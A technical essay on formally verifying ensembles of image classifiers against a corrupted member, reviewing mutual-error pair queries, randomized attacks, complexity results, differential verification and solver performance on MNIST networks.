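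The paper claims that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member. Its results show this for 7 of the 15 cascades, all of them on MNIST. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, so a stronger attack might show it for more cascades.

Mangal and colleagues propose a vote in place of the cascade. The ensemble gets a certificate only if the winner's certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one other class. A member with a certificate can't change its vote within the neighbourhood. Members without one might all switch to the strongest rival, so the rule counts them against the winner, in effect treating each as an arbitrary corrupted member. In the example above, at x = 0.55 there is one certified vote for A and one uncertified vote, so the ensemble correctly gets no certificate.

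Vote counting avoids the cascade's fault because every member's vote counts equally at every input. The voting rule doesn't depend on which members have certificates, and the worst case already includes every way the uncertified members could vote.

A verifier can test an ensemble of five with one arbitrary corrupted member by running a separate, ordinary single-network query around the image for each of the four intact members. If at least three of them are certified to predict the same digit throughout the neighbourhood, they form a majority however the corrupted member votes, so the ensemble predicts that digit there too.

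How well this works depends on where the members' certificates overlap. Mangal and colleagues imagine three members that are each accurate and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, arranged so that two of the three cover each of the first 75. The vote is then certified on 75 inputs, more than any member alone. But if one member is corrupted, the vote is certified only where both of the others are, which in this arrangement is 25 inputs. On real datasets, Mangal and colleagues had difficulty getting enough overlap for voting to improve on the individual members.

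Separate certificates can also be too pessimistic. Two intact members may each misclassify some version of a 7 within the neighbourhood, but never the same version. Neither can then be certified, even though at least three of the four intact members still vote for 7 on every input. Proving this requires a query that contains both members.

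## Checking pairs of members for shared errors

Queries that contain several members can reveal errors they share. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) use such queries to look for attacks that work against every classifier in a set. Amir and colleagues use them to look for inputs that fool two ensemble members at once. Neither paper covers corrupted members, but six of Amir and colleagues' pair queries are enough to decide whether a majority vote of five members can withstand one corrupted member.

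### Random attacks on a set of classifiers

In the setting that Gross and colleagues study, one classifier from a set labels the images, without a vote, and the attacker has to alter the images without knowing which classifier it is. An attack specifies one alteration for each image in a small data set, and the pixel changes in any image may add up to at most ε. A randomised attack chooses among several such attacks with fixed probabilities. Each classifier gets some share of the images wrong on average, and the *misclassification value* of the randomised attack is the lowest of these shares. The set of classifiers is (ε, α)-robust if every randomised attack within the limit ε has a value below α.

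Their example has two classifiers and one data point. Moving the point left fools one classifier, and moving it right fools the other. Either attack alone has a value of 0, because it leaves one classifier correct. An attacker who chooses between the two attacks by tossing a fair coin fools each classifier half the time, which gives a value of 0.5.

This measure can overstate or understate an attack's effect on the majority vote. Suppose three attacks each fool a different one of three classifiers. Choosing among the attacks at random has a value of 1/3, but the majority vote is always correct because two classifiers are right each time. An attack that always makes the same two classifiers choose the same wrong class changes the majority vote every time, but has a value of 0 because the third classifier is never wrong.

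Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether some attack reaches a given value is NP-hard. They start from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input within given bounds whose outputs also lie within given bounds. For each bound, they build a classifier that mislabels a data point exactly when the bound holds. An attack that fools all these classifiers at once is a solution to the original problem. The attack problem is therefore NP-hard even with a single image and no randomness.

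To write the problem as constraints, they need to limit the number of attacks in the mixture. What matters about an attack is how many images it makes each classifier get wrong, so two attacks with the same counts can be merged. With three classifiers and four images, this leaves at most 5³ = 125 attacks. (A standard result on two-player games gives a much lower limit. To reach the highest possible value, the attacker never needs more attacks than there are classifiers.)

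The constraints multiply each attack's probability by a loss of 0 or 1. The SMT version, for the solver Z3, expresses the loss as an if-then-else. The other version is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which all constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. It replaces the product of a probability p and a loss b with a new variable c between 0 and 1 and three inequalities:

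- c ≥ p − 2(1 − b)
- c ≤ p + 2(1 − b)
- c ≤ 2b

If b is 1, they force c to equal p, and if b is 0, they force c to be 0.

The tests covered 29 small problems, each with two or three two-class classifiers and two to four images of 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 pixels. Within 7,200 seconds, the MILP solver Gurobi found an attack for 19 problems, reported the classifiers robust in 8 and left 2 undecided. Z3 solved only four problems, all of which had attacks. The limit ε was at least 50 in every problem with a successful attack and at most 0.3 in every problem reported robust, so the results don't show where between these limits the classifiers become vulnerable.

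One of the robust verdicts, for three classifiers, four images and α = 0.9, is also weaker than it looks because it allows only two attacks in the mixture. Three attacks that each fail on just one image for one classifier, with a different classifier each time, would together reach a value of 11/12 (about 0.92), which is above α, but any two of them would reach at most 0.875.

When Gross and colleagues used Gurobi to maximise the total loss, they reached a value of 1 on all 19 vulnerable problems. They prove that a value of 1 never requires randomness, because every attack in the mixture must already fool every classifier on every image. Of the attacks designed against one classifier at a time, the best reached values between 0.25 and 0.75, and a random choice among them reached 0.33. The advantage in these tests therefore came from attacking all the classifiers together, not from randomising.

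### Mutual errors and the query that finds them

Amir and colleagues search for inputs that two ensemble members both mislabel, and use the results to choose better ensembles. They begin with *agreement points*, inputs that every member labels the same way. Two members have a *mutual error* near an agreement point if changing each pixel by at most ε can produce an input that both members label differently from the agreement point. The two members may give that input different wrong labels.

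The *mutual error score* of two members is the share of agreement points near which they have a mutual error. A member's *uniqueness score* is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other members. For example, if a member of a five-member ensemble has mutual error scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 with the other four, its uniqueness score is 0.8. A low uniqueness score means that the member often errs along with others.

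The query for one pair puts both networks on the same pixel variables. Let a be the agreement point, ℓ its correct label, x the altered image, and yᵢ and zᵢ the two members' logits for digit i. The solver looks for an x that meets three conditions:

- |xₖ − aₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel k
- yᵢ ≥ y_ℓ for at least one digit i other than ℓ
- zⱼ ≥ z_ℓ for at least one digit j other than ℓ

Leaving out softmax does not affect the result here, because the query compares logits only within each member. The query also needs no tolerance, because a tie counts as an error and Marabou's non-strict inequalities express this exactly.

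Each member has nine possible wrong digits, so there are 81 combinations to rule out. To save time, Amir and colleagues tested only the runner-up, the digit with the second-highest score at the agreement point. A SAT verdict still identifies a real mutual error, if ties count as errors, but an UNSAT verdict doesn't rule out one that involves another digit, so the published numbers of mutual errors are minimums. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) uses the same shortcut for Marabou queries on single networks, so its UNSAT verdicts have the same limitation.

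### Results for ten digit networks

Amir and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks, N1 to N10, each with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. Their accuracies ranged only from 96.29% to 96.57%. N1 to N5 formed ensemble E1, with an accuracy of 97.8%, and N6 to N10 formed E2, with 97.3%. The agreement points were 200 images of the digit 0 that all ten networks labelled correctly. Checking all ten pairs in an ensemble at each point, with six values of ε, took 12,000 queries per ensemble.

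The paper lists the verdicts by member, which counts each query twice. Halving the totals gives the following results for each set of 2,000 queries:

| ε | E1: SAT | E1: UNSAT | E1: undecided | E2: SAT | E2: UNSAT | E2: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,986 | 0 | 1 | 1,999 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 1,801 | 1 | 47 | 1,953 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 652 | 1,310 | 38 | 182 | 1,817 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1,199 | 712 | 89 | 465 | 1,535 | 0 |
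| 0.05 | 1,558 | 343 | 99 | 827 | 1,147 | 26 |
| 0.06 | 1,743 | 180 | 77 | 1,185 | 771 | 44 |

E1 had about twice as many mutual errors as E2 (5,364 against 2,707), although E1 was slightly more accurate on the test images. Within E1, N2 had the lowest uniqueness score at every ε except 0.01, but it also had the highest accuracy, so choosing by test accuracy would not have singled it out as the member to replace.

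The selection method replaces a member that has a low uniqueness score with a spare network that scores higher alongside the remaining four. Each replacement must reduce the number of mutual errors at the agreement points, so the process eventually stops. For E1, Amir and colleagues tried replacing N2 or N5 with N9. At ε = 0.04, N2 had a uniqueness score of 36.63%, and N9 scored 72% in its place.

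They then measured the ensembles' *robust accuracy*, the share of images for which the prediction stays correct throughout the neighbourhood. They used 200 random test images, which did not have to be 0s or agreement points. According to the paper's charts, both replacements raised robust accuracy. The new ensembles were also robust in almost every case where E1 had been. In the opposite experiment, replacing N9 or N10, the highest-scoring members of E2, with N4 lowered robust accuracy, as expected.

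Ordinary accuracy changed little, but the paper's figures for it conflict. In the main text, every new ensemble is within 0.2 percentage points of the original, but the appendix gives a range of 97.7% to 98.7% for all four. An ensemble within 0.2 points of E2 could reach at most 97.5%, which is below that range.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, two successive replacements also raised robust accuracy, except for a drop after the first replacement at ε = 0.04. Amir and colleagues attribute this drop to timeouts. On this dataset, however, agreement points from one class ("Coat") did not predict robustness for other classes, so they recommend choosing agreement points whose labels are distributed like those in the training data.

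Pair queries typically took a few seconds, and about 1% of those on the MNIST networks reached the two-hour time limit. But 35% of the MNIST queries on all five networks were still undecided after 24 hours. The choice of images may explain part of this difference, since the pair queries used 0s that every network recognised, while the five-network queries used random images.

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) also queries networks in pairs, but measures disagreement instead of shared errors. It uses a verifier and a binary search to find the greatest distance between two networks' outputs over an input region, and removes networks that tend to disagree with the rest. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes the same method, which could flag a corrupted member that behaves unlike the others but would count two networks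 that always make the same mistake as agreeing.

### Solver against gradient search

A gradient attack can look for mutual errors with less computation. It calculates how each pixel affects the networks' outputs and changes the image accordingly. Amir and colleagues adapted the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes every pixel's value by a fixed amount in the direction that most helps the attack, to target two networks at once.

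Attacking the average of the two networks could fool one by a large margin and leave the other unaffected. The modified attack measures, for each network, how far the right digit leads a rival. A positive lead counts in full towards the total that the attack minimizes, but a negative lead, however large, lowers the total by less than 1. Once one network is wrong, making it more wrong lowers the total only slightly, so further reductions must come mostly from the other network.

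They compared three attacks with the solver on all 45 pairs of networks in each dataset, for a total of 108,000 queries. The solver found 49,978 mutual errors and the best attack found 27,703, about 55% as many:

| | Best attack | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,574 | 16,826 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22,129 | 33,152 |

The best attack took many small steps and accepted any wrong digit, whereas the solver searched only for the runner-up. The solver might have found even more errors if it had searched for any wrong digit too. However, all three attacks were variants of the same method and took only a few seconds, so a stronger attack with more attempts might have narrowed the gap. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) made a similar comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Its verifier, ReluVal, found on average 50% more adversarial inputs than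 the Carlini-Wagner gradient attack.

Gradient attacks can miss shared errors, which makes an ensemble look safer than it is. Averaged over all values of ε, the uniqueness scores from the best attack were 83.1% for E1 and 92.5% for E2, compared with 55% and 77% from the solver. The solver can also return UNSAT, which proves that a pair has no shared error in the region checked. A failed gradient attack doesn't prove this.

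### Deciding the corrupted-member question with pairs

Amir and colleagues do not apply their definition of mutual errors to a corrupted member, but the definition and a count of the votes are enough to resolve that case for majority vote.

An ensemble of five members classifies inputs in a small region around an image with the correct label ℓ. One known member may be corrupted in any way, and the other four are intact. A member *errs* on an input unless it gives ℓ a strictly higher logit than every other class. The ensemble's prediction *fails* if another class gets at least as many votes as ℓ. Corrupting the known member can make the prediction fail somewhere in the region exactly when at least two intact members err on the same input there.

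- Suppose no two intact members ever err on the same input. At every input in the region, at least three of the four vote for ℓ. The other classes share at most two votes, including the corrupted member's, so ℓ wins.
- Suppose two intact members err on the same input x. Then ℓ gets at most two votes from the intact members. Let j be the wrong class that one of the erring members votes for, and let the corrupted member be a network that votes for j on every input. Now j has at least two votes at x, so ℓ does not win outright and the prediction fails.

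The second step works even if the two erring members choose different wrong classes. The intact members then split 2–1–1, and the corrupted member creates a 2–2–1 tie by voting for one of the wrong classes.

Four intact members form six pairs, so six queries decide the question. If all six are UNSAT, the prediction is correct throughout the region, whatever the corrupted member does. If any query is SAT, it gives an input on which some corrupted member would make the prediction wrong, though the member that actually failed might not.

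If any one of the five members might become corrupted, all ten pairs must be checked for the same reason. A mutual error between members 1 and 2 is dangerous if member 3, 4 or 5 becomes corrupted. If no pair has a mutual error, every group of four intact members passes. An owner who still has all five intact networks can run these ten queries before deployment.

The queries must include all nine wrong digits for each member. The runner-up shortcut would leave a gap in the first half of the proof, because two members could err together on digits that the solver never checked.

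The results for E1 and E2 give a rough idea of how often such a guarantee might hold. At ε = 0.01, Marabou found 14 mutual errors in E1, which can affect at most 14 of the 200 images. If full queries gave the same verdicts, majority vote would be safe around at least 186 images (93%), whichever single member was corrupted. At ε = 0.06, 180 queries were UNSAT. Each image needs ten UNSAT verdicts, so at most 18 images (9%) could have a complete proof. For E2, the maximum at the same ε is 77 images. All the test images were 0s that every network recognised, so the guarantee would probably hold for a smaller share of randomly selected digits.

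### Starting with single members

Single-network queries can reduce the number of pairs to check, because a member that never errs in the region cannot have a mutual error with any other. If two of the four intact members pass this test, only the other two need to be checked as a pair. If three pass, no pairs remain.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states a condition of this kind for individual members. For an odd number of models, it proves that a majority vote is robust if more than half of the models always give the same verdict throughout the neighbourhood. This condition is sufficient, but the pair test can succeed when no individual member is robust. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the four intact members err only on these ranges:

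| Member | Range on which it errs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 to 1 |

Each of the four members errs on some range of inputs, so all four single-network queries are SAT. No two of these ranges overlap, so all six pair queries are UNSAT and no fifth member can make the majority vote fail.

### Larger ensembles and more corrupted members

Suppose that f of n members are corrupted and at most e of the intact members err on any one input. The correct class then gets at least n − f − e votes, and all other classes together get at most e + f. The correct class must win if

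n − f − e > e + f, which is the same as e < (n − 2f) / 2.

The solver therefore needs to check groups of the smallest size that breaks this condition:

| Members | Corrupted | Intact errors that are safe | Group size | Queries if positions are known | Queries if positions are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 21 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 35 |
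| 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 70 | 126 |

With seven members, one of them corrupted, checking pairs is no longer enough to tell whether a prediction is safe. If two intact members err together, the majority is still correct as long as the other four are right, so the solver has to look for three intact members that err together. If every triple query is UNSAT, the prediction is safe.

A SAT verdict on a triple in an ensemble of seven is less conclusive than a SAT verdict on a pair in an ensemble of five. If the three erring members choose three different wrong classes and the other three intact members vote correctly, the corrupted member can raise one wrong class to only two votes, and the correct class still wins with three. The prediction fails only if two of the three erring members choose the same wrong class or a fourth intact member also errs. The user can count the votes on the input the solver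 returns, but if that input is harmless, the solver has to search again with this stricter condition. In the first three rows of the table, a SAT verdict always means that a corrupted member could make the prediction fail.

### Timeouts, coverage and the voting rule

An undecided pair matters only if no other pair is SAT, because one mutual error is enough to show that some corrupted member could make the prediction fail. If five pairs are UNSAT and the sixth times out, it remains unknown whether a corrupted member could do so.

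Timeouts can also take up most of the computing time. Checking all 10,000 MNIST test images with six pairs each takes 60,000 queries for one value of ε. At five seconds each, they would take about three and a half days on one machine. If 1% of them instead ran until a two-hour timeout, those 600 queries would take 50 days. Queries that include every wrong digit would probably take longer. The proofs would cover only the neighbourhoods of the test images.

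The pair test doesn't work for the other voting rules. The four intact members in the earlier example, which give the right digit a probability of only 0.6, would pass all six pair queries, but a confident corrupted member can still change their averaged prediction. Summing logits puts no limit on a corrupted member's influence. Amir and colleagues' ensembles average their members' outputs, so the improvements in robust accuracy from replacing members do not show how those ensembles would perform under majority vote.

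## The cost of proving that no counterexample exists

A solver can return SAT once it finds one satisfying input, but to return UNSAT it has to rule out every branch of the search. Each ReLU that bound tightening leaves undecided can double the number of branches. For ensembles with 64 hidden ReLUs per member, the model-failure query contains 384 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁸⁴ (about 4 × 10¹¹⁵) patterns of active and inactive units.

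Some patterns are impossible. In the worked example with one input x, the two ReLUs have four patterns, but only two occur, except at x = 0. Fewer patterns are impossible when the inputs are images. Each of the 384 ReLUs receives a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and if these sums are linearly independent, every pattern occurs for some pixel values, although those values may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The solver therefore has to close most branches after fixing only a few units.

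Proving a query UNSAT can still be quick. In the three-member example, bound tightening alone proves that the query from 0 to 0.4 is UNSAT. When Amir and colleagues tested pairs from ensemble E1 with the smallest pixel changes, nearly all the queries were UNSAT and none timed out. Timeouts were most common at ε = 0.05, where most queries were SAT. A SAT query can also be slow if the only counterexamples lie in a small part of the region.

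### How hard the problem is in theory

A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For ReLU networks, "Do these two networks ever predict different classes?" is such a problem. The certificate lists which ReLUs are active and which class each network predicts, and one linear program then checks whether any input produces that combination. The opposite question, "Do they always agree?", belongs to coNP, where every "no" has a short certificate.

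Teuber and colleagues prove that this second question is coNP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. An earlier proof had shown the same for whether two networks' outputs always stay within a distance ε of each other. The question about a change of class needed a new proof because it combines a non-strict inequality (i is a top class in the first network) with a strict one (j beats i in the second). Teuber and colleagues first show that verifying a single network is NP-complete even when the query contains only strict inequalities. They then construct two networks that disagree exactly on the inputs that satisfy such a query.

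The theorem implies that no polynomial-time method works for every pair of networks unless P = NP. It also implies that some UNSAT verdicts have no short certificate unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Both results concern the worst case, so they don't determine how long a query on digit networks takes.

The theorem is about two single networks, but it extends easily to ensembles. Under the logit sum, an ensemble is itself a ReLU network, with its members side by side and a final layer that adds their logits, so the model-failure check is also in coNP. It is also as hard as the original problem. Take any two networks f and g. Let F consist of f and four dead members, which give every class the same logit, and replace f with g to get C. F predicts what f predicts, and C predicts what g predicts, so a fast method for the model-failure check would also compare f and g quickly.

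The leave-one-out check is equally hard. Suppose the intact members are g and three networks that always output zero, and the corrupted member computes f − g. Then R makes the same predictions as g, and C makes the same predictions as f.

Under majority vote, verifying a prediction against an arbitrary corrupted member means checking that at least three of the four intact members always agree. Suppose two of them always vote for A and a third always votes for B. The prediction is safe if the fourth votes for A, which makes the split 3–1, but not if it votes for B, which makes the split 2–2. Checking whether the fourth member ever votes for B is the ordinary verification problem for one network. Katz and colleagues proved that problem NP-complete, and majority voting leaves it equally hard.

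Only the hardness half of the result carries over to probability averaging. A dead member gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so four dead members leave the ranking of the digits unchanged, and the first construction shows that the check is at least as hard as before. But even with the ReLU states fixed, the constraints contain exponentials, which a linear program can't handle. Teuber and colleagues meet the same obstacle in a version of their problem that uses softmax, and prove only that this version is coNP-hard.

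If an ensemble sums the logits of networks without hidden layers, at most 90 linear programs decide the model-failure check. With majority vote, six such networks classifying ten digits would need at most a million, one for each vote pattern. That is slow, but the number doesn't grow with the size of the image.

### Unknown weights and hidden triggers

So far every weight has been a known number, so everything except the choice of ReLU states has been linear. An operator may instead know only that a memory fault has changed the weights of one member by a limited amount. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that the constraints then become polynomial, because the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs.

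The resulting class, written ∃ℝ, contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm proves that verification with unknown weights is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose units have no activation function, and even if each weight may vary only within a very small interval. With fixed weights, the previously classified verification problems are easy for networks without activation functions. For ReLU networks, proving safety for all permitted weights is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

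Wurm writes that this puts the problem outside the polynomial hierarchy, the family of classes that includes NP and coNP. That is reasonable to expect, but nobody has proved even that ∃ℝ is larger than NP. The theorem also does not settle every ensemble question with unknown weights, because it allows general linear conditions on the outputs, while the checks here test only whether the class changes.

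Under majority vote, verification can be easier if the corrupted member may output anything than if its weights are assumed to be slightly wrong. The four-member query leaves that member out, so it contains no unknown weights. If the query is UNSAT, the guarantee also covers every slightly disturbed version of the corrupted member. A query restricted to small disturbances is needed only if the four-member query is SAT.

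A backdoor is a pattern, or trigger, whose presence in an image makes a tampered network misbehave. The model-failure check looks for one image on which the prediction changes, while a backdoor search looks for one trigger that works on all images in a set, so it combines "there is" with "for all". Wurm proves that the backdoor problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the model-failure check if the trigger's pixels can take only a fixed set of values. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness queries therefore can't replace the backdoor search unless the hierarchy collapses.

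Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian showing that, even after random noise has disturbed every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. This suggests that the hardness does not depend on contrived weights that training would never produce.

### The ensemble compared with itself

Kovács and colleagues included a third task to study how Marabou performs on UNSAT queries. It compares the corrupted ensemble with a copy of itself. The two can't disagree, so the correct result is always UNSAT.

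The size of these queries suggests that the task is much easier than it sounds. For networks without a hidden layer, the equivalence query has 844 variables:

784 pixels + 50 logits + 10 totals = 844

Two separate copies of the ensemble would need 904 variables, including 100 logits and 20 totals. One set of members with two sets of totals would need 854. The published variable count is only large enough for one set of totals. The equations also suggest a single set, because the 60 equations average 655 terms, which matches 50 equations for logits (785 terms each) and ten for totals (six terms each).

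If s and s′ are the same variables, the condition for any pair of digits i and j includes both

sᵢ ≥ sⱼ and sᵢ ≤ sⱼ − 0.001.

Together they imply 0 ≤ −0.001. The contradiction doesn't involve the pixels, weights or ReLUs, and it would be the same for any ensemble of any size. The scripts in the public archive would show whether the two instances have the same totals.

If they do, the task measures how quickly Marabou loads a query, tightens its bounds and works through the disjunction. A solver that starts with the disjunction needs only 90 leaves. If it splits ten ReLUs first, it may have to refute the same 90 cases in each of 1,024 branches, or 92,160 in total, and the running time would then reflect the order of the splits rather than the difficulty of the ensemble.

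Bound tightening can also perform badly on such a contradiction. Suppose both totals lie between −10 and 10. The second inequality lowers the upper bound on sᵢ to 9.999, and the first then lowers the upper bound on sⱼ to the same value. The lower bounds rise by 0.001 in the same way. Each round narrows the range by 0.002, so the bounds would take ten thousand rounds to meet. A linear-programming solver can find the contradiction by adding the two inequalities.

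Marabou crashed on some equivalence queries for the designs with 32 and 64 hidden ReLUs. Kovács and colleagues give no cause and plan to investigate. Two lines of algebra can refute these queries, so the crashes are better evidence of a problem with the solver or the encoding than of UNSAT being hard to prove.

A more informative test would give each copy its own hidden variables. The 64-ReLU design would then have 2,184 variables and 640 ReLUs, and the solver would have to derive that matching units in the two copies are always in the same state. Shuffling the hidden units in one copy would make this harder to detect, as would doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. The rescaling preserves the network's output because ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x), and the correct verdict would still be UNSAT after either change.

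The other two tasks produced some genuine UNSAT verdicts, but Kovács and colleagues plot only the average running time for each group of 50 queries, on a logarithmic scale. If a group contains both SAT and UNSAT queries, the average combines their times. The study therefore does not cleanly measure how long an UNSAT verdict on two different ensembles takes, though some took no longer than the 1,200-second limit.

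### Convolution or size?

Every query on a convolutional ensemble ended in a crash, because the machine ran out of its 32 GB of memory. With two designs, four sets of missing digits, three tasks and 50 ensembles each, that makes 1,200 of the study's 3,000 queries. Kovács and colleagues suspect that Marabou couldn't handle the extra computation that convolutional layers require, though they add that this needs further investigation. The sizes of the model-failure queries suggest a simpler cause:

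| Design | Variables | ReLUs | Equations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 864 | 0 | 80 | mostly SAT |
| 32 hidden ReLUs | 1,248 | 192 | 272 | mostly SAT |
| 64 hidden ReLUs | 1,632 | 384 | 464 | mostly SAT |
| Convolutional, 16 filters | 130,656 | 64,896 | 64,976 | out of memory |
| Convolutional, 32 filters | 260,448 | 129,792 | 129,872 | out of memory |

A three-by-three filter has 26 × 26 positions in a 28-by-28 image, each with its own ReLU. A network with 32 filters therefore has 21,632 ReLUs, and six such networks have 129,792. Even the smallest convolutional query, the equivalence task with 16 filters, has 54,080 ReLUs, about 140 times as many as the largest query on which Marabou returned verdicts.

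The paper understates the parameter counts of its convolutional networks, which obscures this difference. In the larger one, the final layer connects all 21,632 hidden units to ten logits, which takes 216,330 parameters, and the filters add 320, for a total of 216,650. The smaller one has 108,330. The paper lists them at approximately 3,074 and 1,498, against 50,370 for the network with 64 hidden ReLUs, so a reader would conclude that the smallest networks crashed the solver and would blame convolution.

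The query sizes confirm these higher totals. In the larger design, an equation for a hidden unit has ten terms and an equation for a logit has 21,633. This gives an average of 20 terms per equation and a median of 10, exactly as published. The stated counts, by contrast, fit no final layer of ten units at all, because the parameters left over after subtracting the filters and the ten biases aren't divisible by ten. (The counts for the fully connected networks are also slightly off. They should be 50,890 and 25,450, not 50,370 and 25,370.)

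Convolution itself probably didn't cause the problem, because Marabou receives it as ordinary linear equations, and those for the hidden units are short. The whole query for the larger design has about 2.6 million coefficients, compared with 0.3 million for the 64-ReLU design. Storing them takes tens of megabytes, so the solver must have filled the memory with data it generated itself.

One possibility is that Marabou, or the optimisation software it calls, builds a table with a row and a column for every ReLU. At eight bytes per entry, the table would need about 135 GB for the larger design and 34 GB for the smaller. The table's existence is a guess, which a record of memory use could confirm or refute.

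A small experiment would separate the two explanations. A network with one three-by-three filter that moves four pixels at a time has only 49 ReLUs, so an ensemble of six has 294. If Marabou handles this ensemble about as easily as the fully connected ones, size is the problem. There is already some evidence for that, since other researchers have used Marabou on a single convolutional network for traffic signs, in the study of reused conflicts described below.

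### Reasoning about the difference between two networks

An ordinary verifier bounds each network's outputs separately, without using the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) and another ReLU(1.01x), with x between −1 and 1. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 1.01, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1.01, although the true difference is at most 0.01.

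*Differential verification* keeps a bound on the difference itself and updates it at every layer. If the two networks have the values u and v at some unit, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights w and z, the new difference is

wu − zv = w(u − v) + (w − z)v.

The first term carries the old difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the difference in weights. A ReLU can't increase the distance between two numbers, so the difference stays small if the weights are similar. In the example, the difference is at most 0.01 before the ReLU, so it is also at most 0.01 afterwards.

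Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff on this principle. It tracks the two networks and their difference with *zonotopes*, sets that describe each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of terms between −1 and 1. If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff divides the input region in half and tries again. They tested it on collision-avoidance and digit networks, comparing each original with a version from which somebody had removed some of the weights, in some cases followed by more training. The property was that the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε:

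| Networks | Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Median speed-up of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |

The speed-ups cover only queries that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on one refinement step. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit networks, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its gradient attacks. On this evidence, it is sensible to run an attack first and try the difference-based proof only if the attack finds no counterexample.

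None of this helps much in proving that both networks predict the same class. Let D be the largest amount by which class i's lead over class j can shrink from the first network to the second. If i leads by L in the first network, it leads by at least L − D in the second. A same-class check covers every input on which i is a top class, including those where L is almost zero, so j may overtake i even when D is small. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference slowed these checks down, and they argue that any difference-based method would have the same weakness.

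Their remedy is to check only inputs on which the first network is confident. If softmax gives class i a probability of at least δ, with δ between one half and 1, then i leads every other class by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

The lead is 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, and the proof succeeds if it exceeds D. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the properties both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of more than 300.

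The same reasoning simplifies the model-failure check. The four members that F and C share cancel out, so D depends only on the replaced member and the corrupted one:

Dᵢⱼ = the largest value of (aᵢ − aⱼ) − (cᵢ − cⱼ) in the input region.

If F's top digit i leads every other digit j by more than Dᵢⱼ, C also predicts i. Bounding Dᵢⱼ takes two networks instead of six, or 128 ReLUs instead of 384 for the 64-ReLU design. If the networks have no hidden layer and each pixel can range from 0 to 1, Dᵢⱼ can be calculated without a solver by subtracting the weights and adding the positive differences to the difference in biases. An operator could calculate the Dᵢⱼ values once and compare them with F's lead on each new image. This check would cover real images outside any test set, but only for the logit sum.

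The weakness is that Dᵢⱼ may be large. If it is computed over all images, a patch of static might determine its value, and F's lead on a real digit might never be that big. How well the method works depends largely on how the corrupted member was made. Kovács and colleagues trained their corrupted members from scratch, so hidden units in the same position in two networks are unrelated, and the weight differences are as large as the weights. Teuber and colleagues report that larger weight differences can reduce their speed-ups. The method is better suited to a corrupted member that is an altered copy of an intact one. Lin and Wu tested further training and the removal of small weights, which are alterations of the kind VeryDiff was designed for.

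### Reusing what the solver has learned

Checking an ensemble involves many similar queries, and a verifier normally starts each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) changes Marabou so that it keeps some results between queries. When Marabou rules out a branch, it records the combination of ReLU states that led to it as a *conflict*. In a later query, the SAT solver CaDiCaL checks the current branch against these conflicts and may find that the branch is impossible, or that a ReLU must take a particular state to avoid a conflict.

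Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict remains valid if the later query uses the same network and its input region and set of target outputs lie within those of the earlier query. In the one-input example, with p required to be at least 0.8, both states of the first ReLU lead to a contradiction. If the range of x shrinks, both conflicts still hold and the query is UNSAT without further arithmetic. If the requirement on p drops to 0.4, the conflicts can't be reused, because x = 0.45 now satisfies the query with the first ReLU active.

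Elsaleh and colleagues measured modest gains. In one test, Marabou searched for the largest neighbourhood in which a fully connected digit network keeps its prediction. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and Marabou solved 185 of 1,000 images, up from 160. In another test, on queries about a spacecraft controller, Marabou split the input region whenever it ran out of time. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. The third test looked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the traffic-sign network's prediction. The method reached small sets sooner, but the final sets were only about 0.5% smaller.

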